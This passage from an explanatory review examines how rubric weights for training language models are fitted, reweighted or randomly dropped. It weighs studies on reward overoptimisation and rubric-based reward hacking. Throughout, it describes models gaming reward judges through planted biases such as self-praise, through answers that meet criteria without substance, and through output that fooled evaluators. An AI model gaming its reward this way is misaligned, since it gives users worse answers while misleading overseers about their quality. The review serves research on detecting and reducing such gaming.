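| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Takes the context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Go and colleagues describe the two orderings as generally consistent apart from a few criteria. This overstates the agreement, since the rank correlation across all 14 weights is only about 0.27. If answer A is one standard deviation more detailed than answer B, one standard deviation less readable, and otherwise equal, the GPT-3.5 weights give A a 51% chance of being preferred, and the Flan-T5 weights give it 59%.

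Both columns describe the same human preferences. They differ because most of the criteria are positively correlated, so the regression can divide credit between them in different ways, and because a weaker judge may measure a criterion badly. A negative weight on readability means that answers Flan-T5 scored as more readable got slightly less approval when the other criteria were held constant; people may still like readable answers. The negative weight does little harm when the score is used only for prediction, but a model trained on the score is rewarded for being harder to read.

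### Searching for weights that predict test results

Yao and colleagues fitted their weights with a search instead of a regression. The fitted weights raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of coding attempts from 66% to 73%. Each software task has its own criteria and its own weights. The stronger "teacher" model writes the criteria after comparing successful and failed attempts, and a revised set replaces the previous one only if it orders more pairs correctly. The search then tries values between 0 and 5 for one weight at a time and keeps the value that orders the most pairs correctly. Next, it tries swapping a criterion in use for one with a weight of zero. It repeats this from 12 starting points because this kind of search can get stuck.

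A judge does not always give the same attempt the same score, so Yao and colleagues added noise to the fitting. They made 200 altered copies of the judge's five-level scores, moving each score down a level with 10% probability and up a level with 10% probability, and chose the weights with the best average across the copies. Weights that get a pair right by a tiny margin get it wrong in many of the copies, so the search favours weights with wider margins. This protects against random errors by the judge, but not obviously against a model that learns to please the judge, because gaming shifts scores in one direction and only on the attempts where it occurs.

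The improvement to 73% is also weaker evidence than the phrase "held-out pairs" suggests. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into a fitting set and a test set, but didn't divide the attempts themselves. An attempt can therefore appear in both sets with different partners, in which case the weights have already been tuned to its scores. The figure measures how well the weights order attempts from the fitting set in new pairs, and it would probably be lower for new attempts.

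### Choosing criteria by whether they recover a preference

Outcomes can also determine which criteria enter a rubric. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, gave a language model a pair of answers and the human verdict, and asked it for criteria that would explain the verdict. A judge then applied those criteria to the same pair. If the judge picked the wrong answer, the model revised the criteria and tried again, up to ten times.

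This produced a large pool of overlapping criteria. To shorten it, Xie and colleagues represented each criterion as a vector, with similar meanings close together, and repeatedly added the criterion that most enlarged the space spanned by the chosen vectors. For example, a second criterion about clarity adds almost nothing to a set that already has one. The process stopped after 70 preference pairs and left about 60 criteria, which they grouped under five headings.

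The outcome thus serves only as an initial filter, which is easy to pass because each criterion only has to explain the pair that inspired it. The final selection favors variety and ignores how often a criterion is right on other pairs. The criteria also have no numerical weights, and the judge reads the whole list and makes a single decision.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows roughly how much the outcome check contributes. With Qwen3-32B as judge, the full method chose the better answer 82.3% of the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such judges. This was only slightly better than the 82.0% it achieved when the model revised its criteria without checking them against the verdict. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the check raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1%. Choosing criteria for variety instead of at random added 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench.

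### What happened when the fitted scores came under pressure

The rise and fall of the gold score described earlier comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used one reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against those models.

Go and colleagues used the same arrangement to find out whether explicit, fitted weights hold up better than an ordinary reward model. They applied pressure by best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses and the reward picks the one it scores highest. Nothing is trained, and a larger n means more pressure. A standard formula puts the distance between the selected responses and ordinary ones at

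ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. A small Flan-T5 model wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. Two existing reward models, one for each collection and both trained on larger and more varied datasets, supplied the gold scores and also labelled the preference data, so in this experiment the "human" judgments behind the weights were those of a model.

The gap between proxy and gold scores widened with n for every type of reward, but it was smaller for the fitted weights and appeared at a larger n. Go and colleagues summarised this by averaging the proxy and gold scores of the selected responses at each n and computing the rank correlation between the two series. A correlation of 1 means that whenever a larger n raised the proxy score, it raised the gold score too.

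In a separate test, the rewards were fitted to the human preferences, and each reward was used to pick the best of 16 responses. Claude 2, a language model not used in the fitting, compared each pick with a random response from the same 16.

| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score (conversations / forum) | Win rate against a random response (conversations / forum) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.997 / 0.981 | 81.0% / 67.2% |
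| Fitted weights, Flan-T5 as judge | 0.926 / 0.928 | 74.2% / 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.665 / 0.057 | 58.8% / 56.4% |

The lower two rows give the cleanest comparison because both rewards use the same Flan-T5 model and the same data. The ordinary reward model adjusts the network itself to fit the preferences, while the other adjusts only 14 numbers, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns in the data. The first row is less comparable because GPT-3.5 was expensive enough that Go and colleagues stopped at n = 16 and ran the win-rate test only once. Its correlations therefore come from much weaker optimization pressure. On the forum data, the two Flan-T5 rewards differ in win rate by 1.6 points, with standard errors of about 4, which is no evidence of a difference.

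The fitted weights may also account for little of the advantage. When Go and colleagues dropped every criterion except "helpful", which left nothing to weight, the Flan-T5 judge still won 70.7% of its comparisons, against 75.4% with the best six criteria and 74.2% with all 14. Most of the lead over the ordinary reward model therefore came from asking a language model about helpfulness, and the fitted combination added perhaps four points, about the size of the standard errors.

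The experiment dates from 2023, and its models are several generations old. Go and colleagues acknowledge that it used no human evaluators. It also relied on best-of-n selection, which only picks among responses the model would write without being trained on the reward. Training can move a model towards responses it would almost never have produced before, where gaming the reward becomes likely.

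Two later studies did train models. In one, Xie and colleagues had their judge label pairs of responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable without computing a separate reward. They measured win rates against a fixed opponent on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with and without an adjustment that removes the benefit of stylistic features such as length.

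| Source of the labels | Win rate | Win rate after style adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 42.8% |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 50.8% | 46.4% |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% |
| Criteria learned from 70 pairs | 54.2% | 57.0% |

On the unadjusted figures, Skywork's labels and the learned criteria did about equally well. After the adjustment they are almost seven points apart, which would fit the idea that training on Skywork's labels had made the model write at length. Xie and colleagues draw this conclusion and credit criteria such as clarity and conciseness. However, they took the first three rows from an earlier paper and ran only the last one themselves, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. The pressure on the criteria was also limited, because the labels were fixed before training began and the model could not try new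 responses on the judge and learn which ones the judge overrated.

Yao and colleagues tested weights fitted to outcomes most directly, by training a model to maximize the score they produce. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B with reinforcement learning, stopping each coding attempt after 40 steps and using the fitted rubric score as the reward. The comparison model ran every attempt to the end and was rewarded based on the software tests. Both models trained on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, and were tested on 200 others. The researchers ran the experiment on three different splits of the tasks.

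On average, the untrained model solved 44.5% of the test tasks, the model trained on test results 49.7%, and the model trained on rubric scores 51.6%. Rubric training also used about half as many tokens. The gold score showed no sign of falling, with 57.8% of validation tasks solved after 384 training steps and 58.7% after 512. In this experiment, optimising against fixed weights fitted to outcomes improved the model's performance on the outcome they were meant to predict.

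Several features of the experiment made a good result easier to get. The researchers used real test results on the validation tasks to choose which version of each model to report, so a late decline would not have shown up in the final figures. Each task had its own criteria, such as whether the agent used a particular probe to rule out a particular cause, so a habit that exploits one task's criteria may earn nothing on the next. The margins of error, about one point either way, account for random variation in evaluation but not in training. The baseline, training on test results, often gave no signal. It had to discard 34% of its groups because every attempt received the same reward, whereas the rubric method discarded 10%. A reward that gives a signal more often might have produced the two-point lead even with the teacher's original weights.

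The rubric scores and the test results agreed on 73% of pairs before training and on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs during it. Yao and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier figure benefited from familiar attempts, and agreement would have dropped on new ones even if no model had been trained. Some of the drop may also reflect a correlation weakening under optimization pressure, since they note that the model's behaviour drifted away from the attempts used to set the weights.

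### Why equal agreement can give unequal results

All these methods choose weights or criteria by how often they agree with past verdicts. This measure counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect the outcome of optimisation more than others.

Ten answers with true qualities from 1 to 10 form 45 pairs. One set of weights ranks 9 ahead of 10, 7 ahead of 8, and so on down to 1 ahead of 2, which gets five pairs wrong. Another ranks the answers correctly except that it puts the answer of quality 5 first, ahead of the five better answers, so it also gets five pairs wrong. Both sets of weights agree with the true order on 40 of the 45 pairs (89%), but a developer who picks the top-ranked answer gets quality 9 from the first and quality 5 from the second.

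If the answer of quality 5 came first because it had an unusual number of citations, training would lead the model to write more answers like it. The second set of weights would then get worse with use, while the first would stay roughly as good as it was. The 89% figure doesn't distinguish the two sets, so a developer would need to look at which pairs each set gets wrong, and especially at the answers it scores highest.

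Yao and colleagues use mathematics to reach a similar conclusion about training. Reinforcement learning averages over many groups of attempts before each update. If the rubric's errors vary randomly between groups, averaging over B groups divides the resulting error in the update by √B. Their batches contained 16 groups, enough to cut this error to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce errors that push the model the same way in every group. The researchers conclude that accuracy on pairs cannot guarantee a good reward, because a rubric must also be free of bias in any one direction.

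This may be why agreement of only 61% was good enough in their experiment. Using different criteria for each task would tend to scatter the errors, and if they were mostly scattered, most of them cancelled out. Errors don't cancel out this way when a rubric applies the same 14 weights to every prompt, because a rubric that gives too much weight to detail does so on all of them.

Correlated criteria make the problem worse. If helpfulness and detail nearly always went together in past answers, a fit can put the weight on either one with almost no effect on its agreement with past judgments, as the two columns of Go and colleagues' weights illustrate. The choice matters a great deal when a model is trained on the result, because adding detail is easier than being helpful. Past data provide little basis for this choice, so a developer has to make it on other grounds, such as how hard each criterion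 is to game.

### When several rewards turn at different points

Many developers combine separate reward models, one for each aspect of quality, with fixed weights. According to *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024), developers usually search for the weights that make the combined score correlate best with a trusted evaluation. But each component has its own threshold, beyond which a higher score goes with worse results, so weights that suit a short training run may be wrong for a long one.

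The study used only one setting, in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the wording of the original, counting synonyms as matches. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold score was an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

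When the researchers trained the model on either reward alone, the gold score, averaged over five runs, rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. They then plotted the gold score against both rewards together and fitted a smooth surface to the data. The surface's maximum was not at the two proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. Suppose METEOR alone stops being useful at 0.21 and intent alone at 0.48. If each also rises when the model trains on the other, neither separate run shows what happens when both are high, and the best combination might be 0.20 and 0.47. The explanation is plausible, but a single pair of rewards cannot show how the turning point would move with a stronger or weaker correlation. The location of the joint peak is also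 an estimate from the fitted surface, and no single run reached it.

Their remedy gives up fixed weights. Each reward gets a target, its proxy point, and training aims for

closeness to the original model + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where v₁ is the model's current average on reward 1, θ₁ is the target and μ₁ is the weight. (Mathematicians call μ₁ a Lagrange multiplier.) The weights are updated along with the model. As long as v₁ is below its target, μ₁ grows and training concentrates on that reward. Once v₁ passes the target, μ₁ shrinks. In one version it stops at zero, so the reward simply drops out, although it may still drift upwards as training pursues the other. In a second version the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down to its target.

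Moskovitz and colleagues report that their method prevented overoptimisation and improved the evaluation scores. The weights depend only on how far the model is from the target, not on how well a reward has predicted success. Past outcomes influence the weights through the target. For a rubric, this would amount to replacing "citations are worth 0.4" with "citations are worth something until answers average three", which would remove the incentive to add more.

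The method needs the gold score to find the targets. One way is to train several models, track both rewards and the gold score, and fit a surface relating them. The other is to use a single training run, check the gold score at intervals, and have a search procedure propose new targets. This second way saves a lot of computation. It is also the closest design here to re-estimation, since it corrects the reward with evidence gathered while the reward is in use. The checks take few resources when the gold score is an automatic measure, but they are expensive when it comes from human raters, and Moskovitz and colleagues describe periodic checks in general as expensive.

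### What a second fit would need

Refitting explicit weights would at least take little data. Go and colleagues fitted pairs of models to separate samples of the same preferences and found that the two models gave stable, consistent scores once each sample had more than about 500 preference pairs. Ordinary reward models were still inconsistent at that size. A developer with 14 weights could therefore re-estimate them from a few hundred new judgments, though two consistent fits could both be wrong.

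Choosing which data to fit the weights to is harder. In the earlier example of 100 answers, fitting to the new answers alone gives citing a large negative weight. Across all 200 old and new answers, 80 of the 130 with sources are good (62%), compared with 40 of the 70 without sources (57%). Fitting to all 200 therefore leaves citing with a small positive weight, and the model is still rewarded for adding sources that do not improve the answer.

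## Experiments with rubric weights that change during training

Several research groups have changed a rubric's weights while training a model on it. They adjusted each weight according to how the model's latest responses differed on that criterion, or left out criteria at random. They did not refit the weights to later outcomes. They compared their methods with training on fixed weights, which models learn to game.

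### How models game a fixed rubric

A model can earn a higher rubric score because the judge wrongly accepts some of its responses, or by meeting the criteria while giving responses that are worse in ways the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses on the same criteria, so any difference in score came from the judging.

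The researchers tried two training judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker one, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

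The share could have risen even if the model was learning no new tricks. Once a model reliably meets the criteria it is able to meet, they stop appearing among the new acceptances, and errors make up more of what remains. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

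Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect this peak without the panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write answers, and compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

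In 36% of the judges' mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

A better judge does not help when the rubric omits something important. After training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. A later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that the judges without a rubric did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

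*Rubric Dropout* includes a rubric from the same collection that shows how this can happen. It is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. An answer can meet both without telling the reader anything more about age. Changing the weights cannot fully correct such a rubric, because it only redistributes credit among the existing criteria.

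Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their system, CHERRL, uses the reward

clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench with each bias, for eight runs in all.

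The model learned to exploit the bias in six runs, beginning between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two runs for the model to discover it in time. Exploiting the bias could substantially reduce performance. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

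Features tended to catch on sooner when they were more positively correlated with success. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps of each run with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. The two features with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, took 478 and 460 steps to catch on, while the two with the highest, 1.02 and 1.09, took 68 and 116. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the ratio and the step at which the feature caught on was −0.83.

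A likely explanation is that a feature that accompanies good answers spreads along with them, so the model produces it often enough for the bonus to reinforce it. This matters for outcome-fitted weights because they give the most credit to criteria that accompany success. The bonus was the same size in every run, so a feature's association with success may speed up gaming even before it affects any weight. But the evidence consists of six runs, and the feature was not much more common among successful answers in any of them.

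### Weights that follow the model's latest responses

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found that many criteria have no effect in group-based training because all responses to a prompt get the same verdict on them. In responses from two untrained models to 1,300 prompts, 17–26% of criteria were met by every response in the group and 20–33% by none. These criteria carried about half the total weight. The importance weights people had assigned were almost unrelated to how much the responses differed on each criterion.

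Discrimination weights follow those differences instead. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple choice of weight is the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet the criterion. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of them pass. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes DIVA, a method by Cook and colleagues (2026), as grading each criterion on a scale and weighting the grades by their variance across responses.

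Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, starts from importance weights and adjusts them within limits. It groups criteria into categories, such as truthfulness and style, and gives every criterion a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, it updates the factors:

1. Measure the contrast on each criterion as √(p(1 − p) + 0.0001).
2. Divide this by the average contrast in the criterion's category, weighted by importance.
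3. Average the result with 1, and keep it between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. Move the old factor one fifth of the way towards this value.

The criterion's new weight is its importance weight times its factor. POW3R then rescales the weights so that every category keeps the same total.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, and a rubric has three criteria in one category with importance weights of 5, 3 and 2. The table shows each criterion's share of the total weight.

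| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Importance weight | Variance weight | POW3R, first update | POW3R, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 8 of 8 | 50% | 0% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Cites sources | 4 of 8 | 30% | 69.6% | 32.8% | 43.5% |
| States a limitation | 1 of 8 | 20% | 30.4% | 20.8% | 24.1% |

The large drop in the first row has no effect in this example, because all eight answers meet that criterion and GRPO removes any change in overall scale. Only the ratio between the other two criteria affects training. Citing sources counts 1.5 times as much as stating a limitation under the importance weights, 1.8 times as much under POW3R in the long run, and 2.3 times as much under variance weights. When there are several categories, POW3R also strengthens some criteria relative to those in other categories, because it takes weight off any criterion that every answer meets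 and shifts it to the rest of that category.

Neither DIVA nor POW3R measures whether a criterion correlates with success. Citing sources would still get the largest weight in both POW3R's long run and the variance column even if the four answers that did so were no better than the others. As a trick spreads from one answer in eight to four, its variance rises from 0.11 to its maximum of 0.25, so the reward for it grows while the model is learning it. The weight falls once nearly all the answers use the trick, but by then hardly any answers without it remain for training to reinforce.

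An experiment in *RuACT* (2026) shows that criteria can separate responses well and still be poor measures of quality. When every response met a criterion, the researchers added finer criteria on which the responses differed. The share of response pairs with different rewards rose from 66% to 89%, and the rewards' agreement with an independent judge of quality rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled the finer criteria, 90% of pairs got different rewards, but agreement with the judge fell to 53.6%.

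### What POW3R achieved

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on questions about images and three on HealthBench, and averaged three runs for each setting. They compared POW3R with fixed importance weights and with fixed weights that gave every category the same total. The table shows rubric scores on test questions, in percent.

| Model and test | Fixed weights | Fixed, equal categories | POW3R |
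|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, health | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, health | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, health | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R came first in all six rows, 1.6 to 3.1 points ahead of ordinary fixed weights. Part of this lead comes from giving every category the same total weight. POW3R's lead over fixed weights that also do this is 0.8 to 2.2 points, which is a better estimate of what changing the weights contributes.

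Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons. It won 14 of the 18 on general vision benchmarks, each by less than a point. It also won ten of the other 12, which compared rubric scores and the share of answers that met every required criterion.

They also report that POW3R reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The figures come from one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on validation questions about images. POW3R had reached a score of 46% by step 83, fixed weights by step 249, and fixed weights with equal categories by step 332. The fourfold speed-up is therefore relative to the slower alternative, and POW3R was three times as fast as the other. Over the four score levels that all the methods reached, it was 2 to 3.5 times as fast as the better alternative. These ratios are rough because the researchers recorded scores only every 83 steps. They say speed-ups were comparable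 in other settings.

A larger weakness is that the test resembled the training. GPT-5.4-nano judged the responses during training, and GPT-5.4-mini, a larger model from the same family, judged the test answers against rubrics of the same type. The results are good evidence that POW3R helps a model meet its rubrics. They cannot reveal errors that both judges make or answers that meet every criterion but are worse overall.

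### Treating criteria like exam questions

Yazdani and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a response as a candidate in an exam and each criterion as a question. The probability that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The criterion's difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises with quality. A neural network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and the researchers update it at every training step with the latest verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts, given that values near zero are more likely beforehand.

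Suppose that three criteria have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and that quality has a prior variance of 1. Three answers each fail a different criterion and meet the other two, so equal weights give them the same score. Under this model, the reward is 0.34 for the answer that fails the hard criterion, 0.37 for the one that fails the medium criterion, and 0.25 for the one that fails the easy criterion. Failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor answer than failing a hard one.

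Updating the network re-estimates the criteria during training, but uses no data on success. The "quality" it estimates, z, is whatever the criteria have in common. A criterion has high discrimination, a, if its verdicts agree with those on the other criteria, which in effect take the place of an outcome. If a model learned a template that met many criteria without improving the content, the template would raise z. The method also requires a to be positive, so it cannot penalise a criterion that worse answers have become more likely to meet.

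Averaged across four datasets, this reward raised the share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met by 1.7 points over fixed weights and by about 0.8 points over POW3R. Yazdani and colleagues stress that POW3R and DIVA give each criterion one weight for the whole group of responses and have to judge every criterion, whereas item response theory can predict which verdicts would be most informative. A model trained with half the usual number of criteria judged came within 0.1 points of one trained the ordinary way on the full rubric.

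The comparison with POW3R used only one training run per method, so a lead of 0.8 points is weak evidence. Discrimination may also matter less here than difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others. The full model ranked a met criterion above an unmet one 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a version that gave every criterion the same discrimination.

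### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric Dropout does nearly the opposite of discrimination weighting. At each training step, it drops a random part of the rubric, keeps at least three criteria, and computes the reward from the remaining criteria. It scores all responses to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so they remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One set of runs used medical questions for training and the hard part of HealthBench for testing, and the other used science questions for training and ResearchQA for testing. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave the test answers a proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, gave them a gold score.

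With the full rubric and fixed weights, the 8B medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The researchers argue that a judge that was too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. They concede that the gold judge's errors could change as the model's style changes. *Checking the Checkers* describes such a case, in which the trained model's answers fooled the gold judge as well.

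The next table gives results for the 8B medical model. All figures except the best gold score are averages over steps 400 to 600. An overclaimed criterion is one that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects.

| Method | Best gold score | Late gold score | Proxy minus gold | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 38.9% |
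| 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| POW3R | 31.0% | 27.0% | 40.2 | 42.2% |

The best scores with and without dropout are almost equal, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. But finding the peak requires repeated checks with a gold judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the late gold score to 27.7%, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left at each step.

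The effect was larger on science questions. The 8B model's late gold score rose from 50.4% to 57.4% with half the criteria dropped. The 4B model did best with 30% dropped, rising from 41.6% to 47.0%, and the 1.7B model rose from 34.4% to 37.8% with half dropped. The average training reward stayed within about two points of the baseline in every setting. Runs of two passes through the data showed the same advantage for dropout, which suggests that dropout does more than postpone the decline by a few hundred steps.

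The researchers' explanation concerns responses that owe their lead to a single criterion. A response's lead over its group is a sum of contributions, one from each criterion. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, then before GRPO divides by the group's spread, the lead has

average = (1 − f) × full lead

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

Suppose two answers each lead by 0.4, one because of a single criterion and the other because it is 0.1 ahead on each of four. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability one half, both answers lead by 0.2 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first lead and 0.1 for the second. The first lead vanishes half the time, and the second only one time in sixteen. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded less reliably than an answer that is better in many ways.

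The average reward for the trick has not fallen relative to the reward for the better answer, so this argument predicts slower gaming rather than none. The researchers treat it as intuition, not an established mechanism, but some of their observations fit it. Late in training, the baseline model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, while the models trained with dropout wrote more varied answers. Most of the improvement in the gold score came from criteria for substance, such as comparisons and limitations.

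Dropping a criterion has little effect if a near-copy of it remains. The 16 criteria for the question about nursemaid's elbow fall into five groups of similar criteria, and one group of three concerns only how rare the injury is in older children. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together one time in eight. Block dropout drops or keeps each group as a whole, so all three are dropped half the time. The researchers form the groups before training by comparing the wording of the criteria, which requires no extra calls to the judge. Compared with dropping criteria separately, block dropout raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size.

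### Does reweighting make gaming worse?

The table appears to contradict Tyagi and colleagues' results, because POW3R has the lowest gold score and the most overclaimed criteria. *Rubric Dropout* proposes a plausible mechanism, in which weighting by variance puts the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game. This is the danger described above, in which a trick's weight grows as the trick spreads. However, the paper's evidence for this mechanism is a single POW3R run on the medical questions.

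POW3R's late gold score was 1.2 points below that of fixed weights, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers ran one dropout setting twice (the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped separately), the late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, a gap of 3.1 points, although the 8B model may vary less. POW3R scored lower than fixed weights at every late checkpoint, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent evidence.

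The same pair of runs weakens some of the evidence for dropout. In the main results, the researchers use the better run, which is 3.0 points ahead of fixed weights. The other run is 0.1 points behind fixed weights. When they compare block dropout with separate dropout, they use the worse run, which puts block dropout 2.8 points ahead. When the two runs of each kind are averaged, separate dropout is roughly 1.5 points ahead of fixed weights, and block dropout is about 0.9 points ahead of separate dropout. The gains of 5 to 7 points on science questions are harder to attribute to chance, though each also comes from one run per setting.

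The two judges' scores are also less clear evidence than the overclaimed criteria. Adding the gap to the gold score gives a late proxy score of 67.2% for POW3R and 68.5% for fixed weights. Both judges rated POW3R's answers slightly lower than those from fixed weights, by almost the same amount, and the gap between proxy and gold did not grow. The higher rate of overclaiming is consistent with more gaming, but slightly worse generalisation to new questions could also produce most of these figures.

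This version of POW3R also differed from the published method in two ways. The medical rubrics had no categories, so POW3R could shift weight between any two criteria in a rubric. The researchers also applied each new factor in full, without the gradual adjustment in step 4. In the example with eight answers, this would raise the share for citing sources from 30% to 43.5% in one update, compared with 32.8% under the published method. The gradual version is less likely to amplify a trick that spreads quickly, but nobody has shown that using it would have changed the result.

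The quality of the judge may matter too. Suppose that none of eight answers meets a criterion but the judge wrongly accepts four of them. The variance should be zero, but the judge's errors raise it to the maximum of 0.25, so the method gives the criterion more weight because of those errors. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors by the judge would affect how POW3R assigns weights. Their training judge agreed with a more careful reference judge on more than 90% of verdicts. The dropout experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and agreed with their panel on only 83% of medical verdicts.

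*RuACT* provides another comparison. As a baseline for their own method, the researchers built a simple reweighting scheme inspired by POW3R, which multiplies each importance weight by

1 + 2p(1 − p)

This factor is 1 when all the responses agree and 1.5 when they split evenly. Like the version in the dropout experiments, it isn't adjusted gradually. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 for 200 steps, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge, and tested them on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows how many points reweighting gained or lost against fixed weights, according to two evaluation judges.

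| Model and test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, HealthBench | +0.84 | +0.19 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench | −0.84 | −0.30 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | +0.20 | +0.81 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | +1.32 | +0.76 |

Most of the differences are positive, so *RuACT* does not support the idea that reweighting generally harms performance on unfamiliar questions. But the differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. The runs may also have been too short for the harm to appear, since gold scores in the 8B medical experiment did not peak until around step 240. At its best checkpoint in that experiment, POW3R was almost level with fixed weights, and it fell behind only later. A fair test would train the published version of POW3R well past the peak, using a strong training judge in some runs and a weak one in others, and would repeat each setting often enough to distinguish a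 one-point loss from chance.

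## A field experiment on scoring rules that people can game

None of the training experiments set a criterion's weight according to how easily a model could game it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried such weights on people. Their experiment ran in Nairobi in 2019 and January 2020 and imitated lenders who use applicants' phone habits to decide how much to lend. Some borrowers game these lenders. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

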